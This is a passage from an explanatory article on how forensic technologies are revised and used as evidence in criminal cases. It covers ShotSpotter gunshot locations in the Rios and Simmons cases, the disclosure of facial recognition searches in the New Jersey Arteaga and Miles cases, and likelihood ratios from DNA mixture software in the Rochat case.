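His contact with the police is less certain. Mazzone treats undocumented discussions as something Cayabyab conceded, but the court wrote only that there were "indications" he "may have had" them. The New England Innocence Project and Innocence Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), filed in support of Rios, cites trial testimony that a detective told Cayabyab the police believed the alert was tied to a homicide and was in the wrong place. The brief does not establish whether anyone also gave him the address.

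If Cayabyab did not know the address, his result is impressive, because a point placed at random within 300 yards of the alert would have less than a 1% chance of landing within 25 meters of the body. If he did know it, the match shows very little, because he could have kept removing sounds until the location fit. A dated note of what the detective told him would have settled whether he knew.

One detail favors the company. Cayabyab testified that the comments in the original machine-generated report described the activation as "possibly mislocated". If that comment dates from the night of the shooting, somebody doubted the location more than a day before there was a body to match the location to. The court mentioned the comment only in a footnote and did not say who wrote it or when.

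A jury convicted Rios of first-degree murder in 2018. He later sought a new trial, partly based on testimony that Paul Greene, the company's frequent expert witness, had given in a California case in July 2017. Greene had said that analysts adjust the data by hand and that the adjustments are therefore subjective. He called the system's capacity for such reprocessing "simply a byproduct" of its intended use and confirmed that nobody outside the company had validated it. According to the Innocence Projects' brief, two analysts' timings in the California case differed by milliseconds but put the same event 43 meters apart.

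The court upheld the murder conviction, reasoning that the jurors had already heard most of these criticisms during cross-examination and that the other evidence was overwhelming. An acquaintance had secretly recorded Rios describing how he shot Lopez five times. Rios had also made incriminating statements in letters and to several people, and he had sold the revolver for $400. Police had found a bullet a few feet from the body, and a taxi driver had dropped the two men off around the corner after 2 a.m. The court ordered a new trial on several gun-licensing counts for an unrelated reason.

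The Innocence Projects argue the reverse, that the ShotSpotter report made the other witnesses believable. This is somewhat persuasive for the five witnesses who testified under cooperation agreements, especially since a resident who reported a thumping noise had heard no gunshots. It is much less so for the bullet and the recording, which don't depend on the sensors. Cayabyab's location was very probably right. But the evidence that confirms it would have placed the shooting in the alley without him, and it can't show how well his method works in cases without such evidence.

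### Silvon Simmons and the fifth shot

One such case arose in Rochester, New York. On the night of April 1, 2016, Officer Joseph Ferrigno chased Silvon Simmons down a driveway on Immel Street and fired four times, hitting him three times. Ferrigno said Simmons had shot first, but Simmons said he had no gun and had run from a stranger who was pointing one at him. Police found a handgun a few feet from where Simmons fell, and the DNA on it was not his. Since Ferrigno had fired four shots, evidence of a fifth would support his account.

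The software had detected the noise and labeled it a helicopter. The fullest account of what happened next is in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2023), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York in the civil suit Simmons later brought.

| When | Label | Shots | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of April 1 | Helicopter | 3 | Software |
| Shortly before 1 a.m., April 2 | Multiple gunshots | 4 | Robert Bresler, a company employee, "per customer" |
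| The same night | Multiple gunshots | 4, with an earlier fifth noted | Bresler, after listening to longer audio |
| April 8 | Multiple gunshots | 5 | Greene's forensic report |

Police received no alert at the time. They contacted the company, and Mark Wiater of the Rochester police asked whether someone could "listen to a longer portion for additional shots". Bresler found a sound about two seconds before the others and reported it as a gunshot. The company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, approved the release of the longer recording the next morning, as he then did for all such clips.

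Prosecutors charged Simmons with trying to murder Ferrigno. In October 2017 a jury acquitted him of everything except one count of possessing a loaded gun. The trial judge, Christopher Ciaccio, threw out that conviction and ruled that he should have excluded the recording and Greene's testimony that the sounds were gunshots. The Democrat and Chronicle's *Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop* (2018) quotes Ciaccio saying the case "did not have buttressing evidence". Prosecutors conceded that without ShotSpotter they could not prove Simmons had a loaded gun that night, and Ciaccio dismissed the indictment.

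Simmons had sued the city, the officers and the company in March 2017, before the criminal trial, alleging among other things that they had conspired to invent the fifth shot. The federal district judge found no evidence of fabrication. Wiater had not told Bresler how many shots to look for and did not answer when Bresler asked. Simmons pointed out that the company attaches an "MD5" tag, a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes to a file, only when somebody downloads the audio. The judge replied that this might show alteration was possible, but little more. He dismissed the claims against the company in September 2023, concluding that Simmons had shown at most that the company might have mistaken another sound for a gunshot.

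That possibility matters more than the question of fraud, which distracted from it. Two of the changes corrected errors by the software. The noise was gunfire, not a helicopter, and there were at least four shots, because Ferrigno fired four. The fifth shot has no such support, and two witnesses who were not police officers heard only four. Wiater's wording also matters more than the judge allowed. He gave no number, but he asked for *additional* shots. A search for additional shots can raise the count but not lower it, and the person searching expects to find something. A neutral request would have asked the company to list every sharp sound in the ten seconds around the incident and say how gunlike each one was.

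The rest of the suit went to trial in April 2024, and the jury found for the officers and the city on every claim. This time the jurors heard the recording, but the judge barred company employees from giving an opinion on whether the sounds were gunshots. Simmons appealed, and in June 2025 a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025). Simmons had compared the recording to a blurry photograph that means different things to different people. The panel answered that this was why jurors should hear it. It found Ciaccio's ruling a poor comparison, partly because Greene had testified before him as an expert but at this trial testified only to facts, such as how the system makes and stores recordings.

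*Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, a post by company leaders Clark and Dooher subtitled "You Were Wrong", calls the ruling "sharp" and "unambiguous". The ruling was a clear win for the officers but a narrow one on the technology. The company was no longer a party by then, and the order sets no precedent. The panel asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion by admitting the recording. It did not decide whether the first sound was a gunshot, and it left in place the ban on company experts telling the jury that it was.

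The two juries did not necessarily disagree. Prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Simmons fired at Ferrigno, while in the civil case Simmons carried the burden of proof. A juror who could not tell what the first sound was would have had to vote for Simmons at the criminal trial and could well have voted against him at the civil one.

### What the location tests covered

The company's best evidence on location is a police live-fire test that Calhoun and colleagues analyzed. In December 2018, Pittsburgh officers fired 324 shots from three handguns into a bullet trap at nine places, and the system treated them as 162 incidents. In real time, it detected every incident and located all but about five (96.9 percent) within 25 meters. When the engineers later recomputed the locations from random subsets of the sensors, 96 percent of shots were located within 15 meters as long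 as the calculation used at least six sensors.

These are good results from a real city with hills and hard-walled buildings, and the engineers released much of the data so that others could check the arithmetic. But the conditions were favorable. Wind was light, and there were 7.5 to 12.4 sensors per square kilometer around the firing positions, compared with the usual fifteen to twenty per square mile that Max gives, or about six to eight per square kilometer. On average, between 10 and 18 sensors were used to locate each shot.

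The 15-meter result came from subsets of sensors whose sounds the software had already accepted as traveling nearly straight, so it measures how accurate the calculation is once somebody has chosen the right sounds. That limit matters for forensic reports. In *Rios*, the software had evidently chosen some wrong sounds, and the question was whether a person could choose better, which the Pittsburgh study did not test. Cayabyab testified that the company did not test its sensors for the effect of echoes or buildings.

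The older trial in Redwood City, California, included human corrections but combined them with the software's automatic locations. It also counted as a success one shooting that the system had missed and a person had located by hand, according to a 2021 review by the acoustics researchers John Hansen and Hynek Bořil, which the New England Innocence Project and Innocence Project quote. Neither study reports how accurate analysts are when they relocate a shot by hand, which a juror in a case like *Rios* needs to know.

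The company's marketing claims don't fill the gap. Cayabyab told the jury that the company guaranteed to capture 80 percent of detectable gunfire within 25 meters, and he agreed that this was a statement of company policy. Greene had testified in California that the guarantee came from the sales and marketing department. The alert in *Rios* was off by seven to eleven times the guaranteed 25 meters.

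### When a revision is a correction

SoundThinking has a reasonable case for reprocessing. It built the live system to send officers somewhere within a minute, using whatever arrives in the first seconds. Jurors at a trial two years later need the best available answer, and it would be odd to hold them to a location known to be distorted by an echo. Reprocessing can also help a defendant. SoundThinking notes that lawyers use forensic reports to challenge accounts as well as to support them, and if the longer audio from Immel Street had contained only four shots, it would have helped Simmons. The company also says its experts have testified in more than 400 cases in 25 states, although that number does not measure their accuracy.

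Greene's admission that the adjustments are subjective does not defeat this argument. Radiologists make subjective judgments too, and researchers can measure how often they are right. Researchers could test gunshot analysts the same way at little cost. They could give several analysts only the sensor data from known test shots, including ones that the software mislocated, and compare their answers with the truth and with one another. They could start with the Pittsburgh recordings. Until someone runs such a test, a judge can examine only the individual revision.

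A revised location deserves far more trust if five or more sensors agree on it than if only three do, because three arrival times will nearly always fit some location. The location should also stay about the same when the analyst removes one more sensor. If it moves from the alley to the next street, the data did not determine it. The analyst should be able to justify rejecting a sound without knowing where the body was, for instance because it arrived 300 milliseconds after the time calculated from the other seven sensors.

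A shot count is harder to check in this way. Geometry can show that a sound came from the driveway at 9:09:35, but not that it was a gunshot rather than a car door or a slammed gate. To tell these apart, an analyst relies on the shape of the sound, and the comparison should include the four shots Ferrigno is known to have fired from almost the same spot.

All of this requires a list of the sensors, their arrival times, and which ones the analyst used or rejected. Such a list can be shared without revealing the sensors' locations, which courts often redact to protect the property owners who host them from retaliation. In their own data, Calhoun and colleagues gave each sensor's position relative to a secret starting point, so anyone can redo the calculation without learning which property a microphone is on.

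## Facial recognition: how a list of candidates becomes a match

In *Rios* and the Simmons prosecution, the company's analyst testified and answered questions about the revision, but jurors rarely hear from the person who ran a face search, even though that person or a colleague reduced a list of candidates to one name. Two New Jersey prosecutions, of Francisco Arteaga for robbery and Tybear Miles for murder, made an unusual amount of this process public.

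### Choosing and editing the picture

The probe image may be a still from a shop's security camera or a photograph from social media. According to *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (Frascella, Kunkler and colleagues, 2025), which three advocacy groups filed in support of Miles, no law enforcement agency requires probe images to meet a minimum quality.

The accuracy of facial recognition depends heavily on the quality of the images and the algorithm. *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae* (Lerer, 2025), prepared for New Jersey's public defender, collects several results from tests of face-matching algorithms by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In a 2011 test, accuracy was only 15 percent on the pairs of photographs that were hardest to match. In a 2017 test on video of people who weren't posing, only a small minority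 of algorithms were highly accurate, and only with carefully placed cameras and small databases. A later round of tests found that some vendors' error rates were several orders of magnitude higher than the leaders'.

These figures are old, and a result from 2011 is a poor guide to an algorithm that police use now. NIST published a newer evaluation in April 2025, but even a good result in a current test shows how an algorithm performs on NIST's pictures, not on one officer's still of a man in a hat. In 2024 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that there is no simple answer to how good face recognition is, because accuracy depends on both the pictures and the algorithm. NIST and a federal working group therefore recommend that each agency test a system on its own data.

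Officers and analysts often edit the probe before they search. Some edits only turn the face toward the viewer or even out the light. Others add features that the camera never recorded. Clare Garvie, then a researcher at Georgetown University's law school, reported in 2019 that New York police had pasted other people's features onto a probe and had mirrored half a face to make a whole one. Few faces are symmetrical, so the mirrored half usually differs from the person's real face. When a probe contains added features, a close match is based partly on what the editor supplied.

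### Turning a face into numbers

The string of numbers the software makes from a face is called a *template*. Older systems measured distances between features such as the eyes and nose. Newer ones use a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Developers train it on many pairs of photographs of the same person, and it adjusts its calculations until the two photographs in a pair produce similar templates. A network trained on few faces of a certain kind usually performs worse on that kind. Lerer cites the National Academies' finding that errors are more common for women and for Black, East Asian and South Asian people.

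One common way to compare two templates is to multiply their numbers position by position and add up the products. Suppose a template had only three numbers and the probe's were (0.6, 0.8, 0). A mugshot with the template (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. One with the template (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48, and a copy of the probe would score 1. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, most of which don't correspond to a simple feature such as the width of a nose.

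A score of 0.96 measures resemblance and does not mean there is a 96 percent chance of a true match. Each developer also uses its own scale, so scores from different companies' software can't be compared.

### The cutoff and the candidate list

An agency can set a *threshold*, the minimum score a photograph needs for the software to return it. The threshold determines the *false match rate*, the share of comparisons between different people that meet it. At the rate in the earlier example, 1 in 100,000, a search of ten million photographs returns photographs of about a hundred people other than the culprit. If the culprit is in the database and his photograph meets the threshold, he is one of about 101 candidates. An officer who picked one at random would be right about 1 percent of the time.

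A stricter threshold returns fewer strangers but rejects more true matches. At 1 in 10 million, the same search returns one stranger on average, and at least one about 63 percent of the time. True matches are especially likely to be rejected when the probe is blurred, because a bad picture of a man scores poorly even against his own mugshot.

Police usually search without a threshold so that they don't miss the culprit. Lerer, again citing the National Academies, explains that investigators set the software to return a fixed number of faces, however poor the scores. Suppose detectives search New York and New Jersey mugshots for a robber who has never had one taken in either state. If they ask for ten faces, they get ten people who are all innocent of the robbery. The person at the top of the list is whoever in the database looks most like the robber.

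A system can be accurate and still produce many wrong leads. Suppose police run 100 searches, and the culprit is in the database in 60 of them. If the software ranks him first in 54 of those 60, its maker can truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy. But the top candidate is the wrong person in the other 6 searches and in the 40 where the culprit is not in the database, which makes 46 wrong leads out of 100. Detroit's police chief estimated in 2020 that his city's system, used alone, would misidentify someone about 96 percent of the time. If he was right, most of the culprits were missing from the database or most of the probe images were too poor to place them first.

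Lerer writes that the false positive rate of such a setup is 100 percent, because every list includes people who are not the culprit. That is correct but sounds worse than it is, since nobody is accused until a person chooses a candidate from the list.

### The analyst's pick and the witness

The person choosing has to reject every wrong face on the list, and small error rates add up. If an analyst wrongly accepts 1 percent of strangers' faces, and the culprit is absent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance among n faces is

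1 − 0.99ⁿ

For ten faces that is about 10 percent, for fifty about 40 percent, and for two hundred 87 percent. New York's police system returns two hundred candidates for each search, according to a source cited in *Brief of Amici Curiae the American Civil Liberties Union* (2025).

The formula assumes that each judgment is independent and that the analyst looks at every face, so it is only a rough guide. Real reviewers may have an error rate above 1 percent. In a 2015 study by David White and colleagues, people chose from software-generated lists under nearly realistic conditions. They did so poorly that the study estimated the whole system's accuracy at about half of what tests of the software alone would suggest. Analysts need no particular degree or training. Some systems can show them a candidate's criminal history or gang ties, which have nothing to do with whether two faces match. Experiments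 have also found that a computer's suggestion can bias the person checking it.

Detectives often put the chosen face in a *photo array*, a set of pictures that normally has one suspect and five *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. If the analyst picked the wrong man, the culprit isn't in the array, but the witness may still choose someone. A witness with a hazy memory will probably find the suspect the most familiar, because the software picked him out of a huge database for his resemblance to the culprit's face, while an officer picked the fillers for general features such as age, sex and beard.

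The witness's identification then seems to confirm the search, although both rest on the same resemblance. A look-alike close enough to cause a false match in the software is also more likely than a random stranger to be misidentified by the witness.

### *State v. Arteaga*

On November 29, 2019, a man walked into a store in West New York, New Jersey, struck an employee with a pistol and left with $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence center, where an investigator found no matches but offered to try again with a better image. Instead, the detectives sent all the raw footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there captured a different still, ran a search with it and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the store manager then each picked him from a photo array. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New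 Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) recounts these events.

The two searches may have used different pictures, databases, software or standards for what counts as a match. Without knowing which of these differed, nobody can tell whether New York's result was better than New Jersey's or whether New York only used a looser standard for naming someone.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items about the New York search. Prosecutors handed over two: the photograph of Arteaga with its score and the list of leading candidates. The trial judge refused to order the rest. She reasoned that the search had only supplied one more photograph, that the arrest was based on the witnesses' choices, and that the New York police were outside the prosecutor's control.

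The appeals court reversed her decision on June 7, 2023. It held that the New York detective was part of the prosecution's team because the detective ran the search at New Jersey's request. The defense needed the material to challenge the identifications and the investigation, and to look for another culprit. But the court refused to exclude the two witnesses' identifications because it found that the flaws in the procedure were not serious enough.

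Prosecutors then told the trial court that they could not obtain the remaining eleven items. Arteaga pleaded guilty in exchange for a sentence only slightly longer than the time he had already spent in jail, and the case ended without anybody testing the search. His plea is weak evidence that the match was right, since even an innocent man has a strong reason to plead guilty if it means he can go home soon.

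### *State v. Miles*

Someone shot and killed Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City on the night of June 5, 2021. *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court opinion, describes the investigation. At the scene, a bystander gave police a note identifying the shooter as a man with dreadlocks whose last name was Collins. The next day, officers showed a confidential informant footage from a street camera two blocks away, recorded about four minutes before the call about the shooting. The informant, who had not seen the killing, recognized two men, "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz", and gave officers their Instagram usernames. The informant also gave details about Fat Daddy's girlfriend, including her car.

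Officer Teddy Roque downloaded Fat Daddy's profile picture and ran it through a face search that New York and New Jersey agencies share. He reported that the search "revealed a positive match" for Tybear Miles. Police later showed the informant a mugshot of Miles, and the informant confirmed that he was Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend identified him in stills from a grocery store camera, taken about ninety minutes before the shooting. A local man recognized someone in that footage as "Fats" or "Fat Daddy".

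In 2024 the defense asked for the same thirteen items that Arteaga had won. Prosecutors produced four pages, which appear to come from two searches. The pages list ten candidates for each search, without scores. In the search with NEC's software, Miles was eighth, behind other people. In the search with Rank One's software, the first five results were different photographs of him, followed by five other people. Roque therefore reclassified a candidate by calling him a "positive match," much like writing "identified" beside his name.

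The Rank One result favors Miles as the man in the profile picture, but less strongly than five separate hits would suggest. A stranger who looked like Fat Daddy would look like him in most of the stranger's mugshots, so the five photographs are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Someone with many photographs in a database also has more chances to appear on a list. If both companies' software searched the same photographs, the NEC result is also odd, because NEC's software ranked at least seven other photographs above every picture of Miles.

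The state police searched their files and found no record of a request with Miles's name or case number. Lerer concluded that it was unclear where the results had come from. One innocent explanation is that Roque may never have sent a request, since he wrote that he had imported the photograph himself. In that case, the defense still needs to know who keeps the records of the system he used and whether they include any edits to the picture.

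### Only a lead?

Signorelli (2025) argued in *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* that none of this was relevant, because the informant had supplied a nickname, an Instagram account, an address and a car before anyone ran a search, and those details would have led police to Miles anyway. The relatives and the local man knew him and identified him from video, not from a photograph the software had found. Prosecutors did not plan to mention the search at trial. The state's association of police chiefs also called the search's role minimal (NJSACOP, 2025).

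Signorelli cited rulings from New York, Maryland, Florida and elsewhere that treated face searches as ordinary investigative tools. In *People v. Knight*, a 2020 New York case, a detective had viewed and saved only the first thirteen candidates. The court found that handing over those thirteen was enough, because no witness had seen the images.

The state's argument is strong on the facts of this case. An informant who knows a man is much less likely to be fooled by a look-alike than a robbery victim who saw a stranger for a minute. The search very probably gave police the right name for Fat Daddy. Signorelli also described video of Miles arguing with McPherson shortly before the shots, then walking away afterward with what looked like a handgun while other men ran. If that description is accurate, the important evidence has nothing to do with face matching.

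Lerer replied that if a second informant had given police Miles's name, prosecutors would have to disclose what they knew about that informant's reliability, even if other people later recognized Miles. She saw no reason to excuse them from this when the name came from software. The Attorney General, though on the state's side, accepted that it was prudent to disclose which picture police had searched with and which matches came back, because those facts are easy to produce and more likely to matter.

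On June 24, 2026, the court ruled that Miles was entitled to information about the search even though the state won't use it at trial. It gave three reasons.

- **The identifications.** Nobody identified Miles as the shooter. The informant recognized a man by nickname, and as far as the record shows, police attached the name Miles to him through the search. This reason is weaker here than in Arteaga's case, because the sister and ex-girlfriend never saw the search photograph and did not need software to recognize him.
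- **The investigation.** Miles can question the officers about how they used the software and what they knew about its reliability. He can also ask why they obtained a mugshot of him but not of Parkz, and whether they would have interviewed his sister without the search. This is the most persuasive of the reasons in his case. Prosecutors said that the informant's tip would have led to Miles anyway, and he can't test that claim without knowing what the search contributed.
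- **Another culprit.** Other people ranked above Miles in one search and below him in the other. In a case like Arteaga's, where the probe showed the robber, each of those candidates is a possible robber. In Miles's case the probe showed the owner of an Instagram account, so another candidate matters mainly if the police had the wrong man for Fat Daddy.

Two of the reasons are weak in this case, but that does not undermine the rule. If prosecutors could withhold a search whenever they felt sure of their other evidence, they would withhold it when they were confident but wrong. The material the court ordered is also mostly a few pages that somebody should already have.

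### What *Miles* requires and what it left open

The court refused to treat the thirteen items as a fixed checklist, but wrote that basic information about the tool and its use will be the minimum in most cases. The table pairs the items with the steps of a search.

| Step | Items granted to Arteaga | After *Miles* |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the probe | 6: the original picture | Required |
| Editing it | 7: every edited copy, with a list of changes | Required |
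| Turning the face into numbers | 1: software, maker, version and year; 2: source code; 3: the facial features it measures | 1 required; 2 not for now; 3 not mentioned by number, and withheld for now if proprietary |
| Accuracy | 4: error rates and how somebody calculated them; 5: results in NIST's tests | 5 required; 4 at least where public |
| Database | 11: size, sources, upkeep and access | Required in general terms |
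| Scores | 9: the scale and what it means | Required |
| Candidate list | 8: the matched photograph, with rank and score; 10: the whole list, or its first twenty | Already partly produced |
| Analyst's pick | 12: the analyst's report and notes; 13: the analyst's name and training | Required |
| Photograph shown to a witness | None | New Jersey's separate rules on eyewitness identification apply |

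The court reversed the order to produce source code, the human-readable text of the program, and postponed any disclosure of it until the defense shows a particular need. Miles's lawyer had told the justices, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." *Letter in Lieu of Brief on Behalf of the State* (Signorelli, 2026) quotes Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed his own brief, as saying that items 2 and 3 would help little because people cannot readily interpret the neural networks in current systems. If King is right, the postponement hurts Miles less than it seems to. An expert can use a version number to find the software's test results and the edited probe to see whether anyone altered the face.

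The opinion did not decide whether either company's software is reliable. It also left the trial judge to choose a remedy if prosecutors cannot produce what the court ordered. That gap is serious, because prosecutors from the same county said in Arteaga's case that they could not produce what the court had ordered, and they still obtained a conviction. A judge could bar some evidence or tell jurors that they may hold the missing records against the state. If the judge does neither, a police department is better off keeping no records.

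### Undisclosed searches and wrongful arrests

Many defendants never ask for the thirteen items because nobody tells them about the search. Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* describes a Washington Post investigation that found police departments across the country had obscured their use of the technology. Arteaga's lawyers called his case the first known and disclosed use in New Jersey.

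Even when the defense learns of a search, it may not get the list of candidates. In *United States v. Delisfort*, a 2025 military case, the government had no way of identifying the defendant except a face search, yet it never disclosed the other candidates to him or listed the person who ran the search as a witness. The court dismissed the case, though the government could bring it again. In *State v. Archambault*, a 2024 Minnesota case, the authorities had not preserved the original list. The judge excluded the face-matching evidence as unreliable but let the prosecution continue because someone had identified the defendant independently.

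Nobody keeps an official count of people whom police wrongly arrested after a face search. Frascella and colleagues reported at least eight in the United States as of January 2025, most of them Black. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported over a dozen by June 2026. Both figures are minimums, since an innocent person can be counted only after learning that a search took place. Neither figure gives an error rate without the number of searches.

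Two of the known cases have direct links to Miles's. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after searching with software from NEC and Rank One, the same two companies as in Miles's case. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail after a false arrest in Woodbridge, New Jersey, and the ACLU writes that the regional system behind the Miles search also figured in that arrest.

More recent arrests have led to lawsuits. In July 2025, federal marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old Tennessee woman, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She claims that police in Fargo, North Dakota, treated the facial recognition result as grounds for arrest without corroborating it, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). She spent six months in jail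 and is suing for $10 million. The plaintiff in the Florida case is suing several police agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026) describes a suit in Reno, Nevada, over police training and reliance on a private security system.

In a Kentucky case, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss his suit against the detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy already allowed officers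 to use face searches only to generate leads.

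## DNA software: how an unclear mixture becomes a number

DNA software returns a single number instead of a list of candidates. An analyst makes most of the choices that shape this number before running the software, while preparing the data and entering the settings. The two best-known programs are STRmix, from New Zealand and Australia, and TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. New York City's crime laboratory wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it from 2011 until 2017.

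### From a few cells to a row of peaks

In the 1990s, a laboratory needed thousands of cells to produce a DNA profile, from a visible bloodstain for example. Today it can work with the few skin cells someone leaves by handling an object, according to *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for NIST. More sensitive tests also pick up DNA from bystanders, because people constantly shed DNA and carry traces of it from one surface to another.

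Analysts call each standard location on the genome a *locus* (plural *loci*) and each version of the DNA found there an *allele*, which they label with a number. Everyone has two alleles at a locus, one from each parent, and the two can be the same. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and an instrument shows the copied alleles as peaks, with heights measured in relative fluorescent units (rfu). More DNA normally makes a taller peak.

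When there is very little DNA, chance has a large effect on the peaks. A cell holds about six picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA. In the New Jersey murder case against Daniel Rochat, FST analyzed a mixture of 25 picograms, about four cells' worth. Copying from so little can miss an allele, which analysts call *drop-out*, or leave one of a person's two peaks much lower than the other. It can also exaggerate *stutter*, a false peak created by the copying. *Drop-in* is an allele that doesn't belong, often from a stray fragment of somebody else's DNA.

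The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (2022) describes how the New York laboratory dealt with these effects. For samples under 100 picograms, it ran 31 copying cycles instead of 28, tested the sample three times, and kept only alleles that appeared at least twice. This rule is much better at removing false alleles than at recovering lost ones. A false allele with a 5 percent chance of appearing in each test will pass the rule in under 1 percent of samples, but a real allele that drops out half the time will fail it in half of all samples. Heather Coyle, an expert for Rochat, objected that the discarded peaks can be the only sign of another person.

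### How the software weighs the possibilities

As a formula, the likelihood ratio is

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA data, and the vertical bar means "given". Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis, for example that the defendant and one unknown person left the DNA. Hd is the alternative, for example that two unknown people did.

To calculate either probability, the software has to work out which *genotypes* (pairs of alleles) could have produced the peaks. FST used only which alleles were present. STRmix and TrueAllele also use the heights of the peaks, and there are far too many combinations of genotypes and amounts of DNA to check one by one, so they rely on repeated random sampling. The program starts with a guess about each person's genotype and how much DNA each person left. It calculates the peaks that guess would produce and compares them with the real ones. Then it changes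 the guess at random. It keeps a change that improves the fit and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, less often the worse the fit gets. After discarding the early steps, it counts how often each genotype came up. A genotype that came up in 45 percent of the remaining steps gets a *weight* of 0.45.

Suppose a victim has alleles 14 and 15 at one locus, and a mixture of the victim's DNA and one other person's shows tall peaks at 14 and 15 and a small one at 17. The other person has at least one 17. That person's second allele could be another 17, a 14 or 15 hidden under the victim's peaks, or a different allele that dropped out. Suppose also that 10 percent of the population's alleles at this locus are 14s, 10 percent are 15s and 20 percent are 17s.

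| Other person's genotype | Weight | Share of the population | Weight × share | Ratio for a suspect with this genotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 and 17 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.018 | 9 |
| 14 and 17 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 5 |
| 15 and 17 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 5 |
| 17 and a missing allele | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.012 | 1 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.050 | |

Each ratio is the weight of the suspect's genotype divided by 0.050, the average weight for a stranger. A suspect with alleles 17 and 19 gets a ratio of 1, so this locus counts neither for nor against him. If the peak at 17 were taller, it would be less plausible that the 19 allele had gone undetected, and the software might reduce the weight from 0.05 to 0.004. The suspect's ratio would then be about 0.1, meaning the data are about ten times more probable if a stranger left the DNA than if he did.

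The software multiplies the ratios for all the loci. If the others multiply to 1,000, this one lowers the total to 100, so leaving it out raises the total tenfold.

Even a likelihood ratio of 1,000 may not be enough to make the suspect the likely source. The odds after the DNA evidence equal the odds before it times the ratio. If the other evidence fits about 10,000 people equally well, the suspect starts at odds of about 1 to 10,000, and a ratio of 1,000 raises them only to about 1 to 10, or a 9 percent chance.

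Witnesses often reverse the meaning of the ratio. The analyst in Rochat's trial told jurors that a mixture was about 71.2 million times more likely to have come from the victim and another person than from two unknown people. FST had calculated how much more probable the *data* were if the victim was a contributor. The error hardly matters with a ratio that large, but a juror who hears a ratio of 1,000 described this way may mistake a 9 percent chance that the person contributed for a 99.9 percent chance.

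### What the analyst sets

Butler and colleagues write that people assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them, and that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. Two competent analysts can get different numbers from the same peaks if they enter different settings.

The number's meaning depends on which two *hypotheses* are compared. Barbara Vernieri, a real estate agent, was murdered at her New Jersey home in 2012, and Rochat was the son of the man who owned her agency. Investigators swabbed the kitchen sink of a condominium that Rochat could use. The 71.2 million concerned Vernieri's DNA. When FST compared Rochat with an unknown person as the second contributor, the data were 575 times more probable with the unknown person. Dividing 71.2 million by 575 gives about 124,000. An analyst could therefore have truthfully reported that the data were roughly 124,000 times more probable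 if Vernieri and Rochat left the DNA than if two unknown people did, even though the same data were evidence against Rochat being a contributor. A test of whether one person contributed to a mixture should compare hypotheses that differ only in that person.

The *number of contributors* is an estimate. Nobody has more than two alleles at a locus, so five real peaks mean at least three people, but three people who share alleles can look like two. For example, a locus might have four peaks, each for an allele with a population frequency of 10 percent, and the suspect might have two copies of the first allele. In a simple model that ignores peak heights, drop-out and drop-in, if the analyst enters two contributors, the other person would have to supply the remaining three alleles. That is impossible, so the likelihood ratio is zero and the suspect is excluded. If the analyst enters three, the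 probability that the other two people supply the three missing alleles and none outside the four is 0.0060. The probability that three strangers would produce exactly these four peaks is 0.00156, so the ratio is 3.8, which favors including the suspect.

For a suspect who has the first and second alleles, adding a third person helps the defense instead. The ratio falls only from 8.3 to 7.1, but the same change at twenty loci makes the combined ratio about 28 times smaller.

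The *analytical threshold* is the height below which the analysis ignores a peak. Raising it from 30 to 50 rfu removes some noise but also some real alleles. Suppose the second person in a mixture left a peak of 40 rfu at allele 21, and the suspect has no 21. The peak counts against his being that person at the lower threshold, but the analysis ignores it at the higher one. TrueAllele uses faint peaks that other methods discard. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (2022), New York's top court upheld the general acceptance of this approach.

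The number of runs matters because the software samples at random and gives a slightly different answer each time. More sampling steps reduce the variation, and STRmix's developers allow for it by using a low estimate, the bottom of a 99 percent range. If an analyst reports only the highest of several runs, the reported number depends partly on the analyst's choice.

The *reference population* supplies the allele frequencies. FST calculated a ratio for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), and the laboratory reported the lowest, which protects the defendant if the analyst doesn't know the culprit's background.

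FST used drop-out rates that the laboratory had fixed in advance, instead of estimating them from the sample. Eli Shapiro, a former assistant director of the laboratory who testified for Rochat, said that using a rate of 5 percent when the true rate was 50 percent could change a ratio by a factor of thousands or millions.

### FST's missing loci

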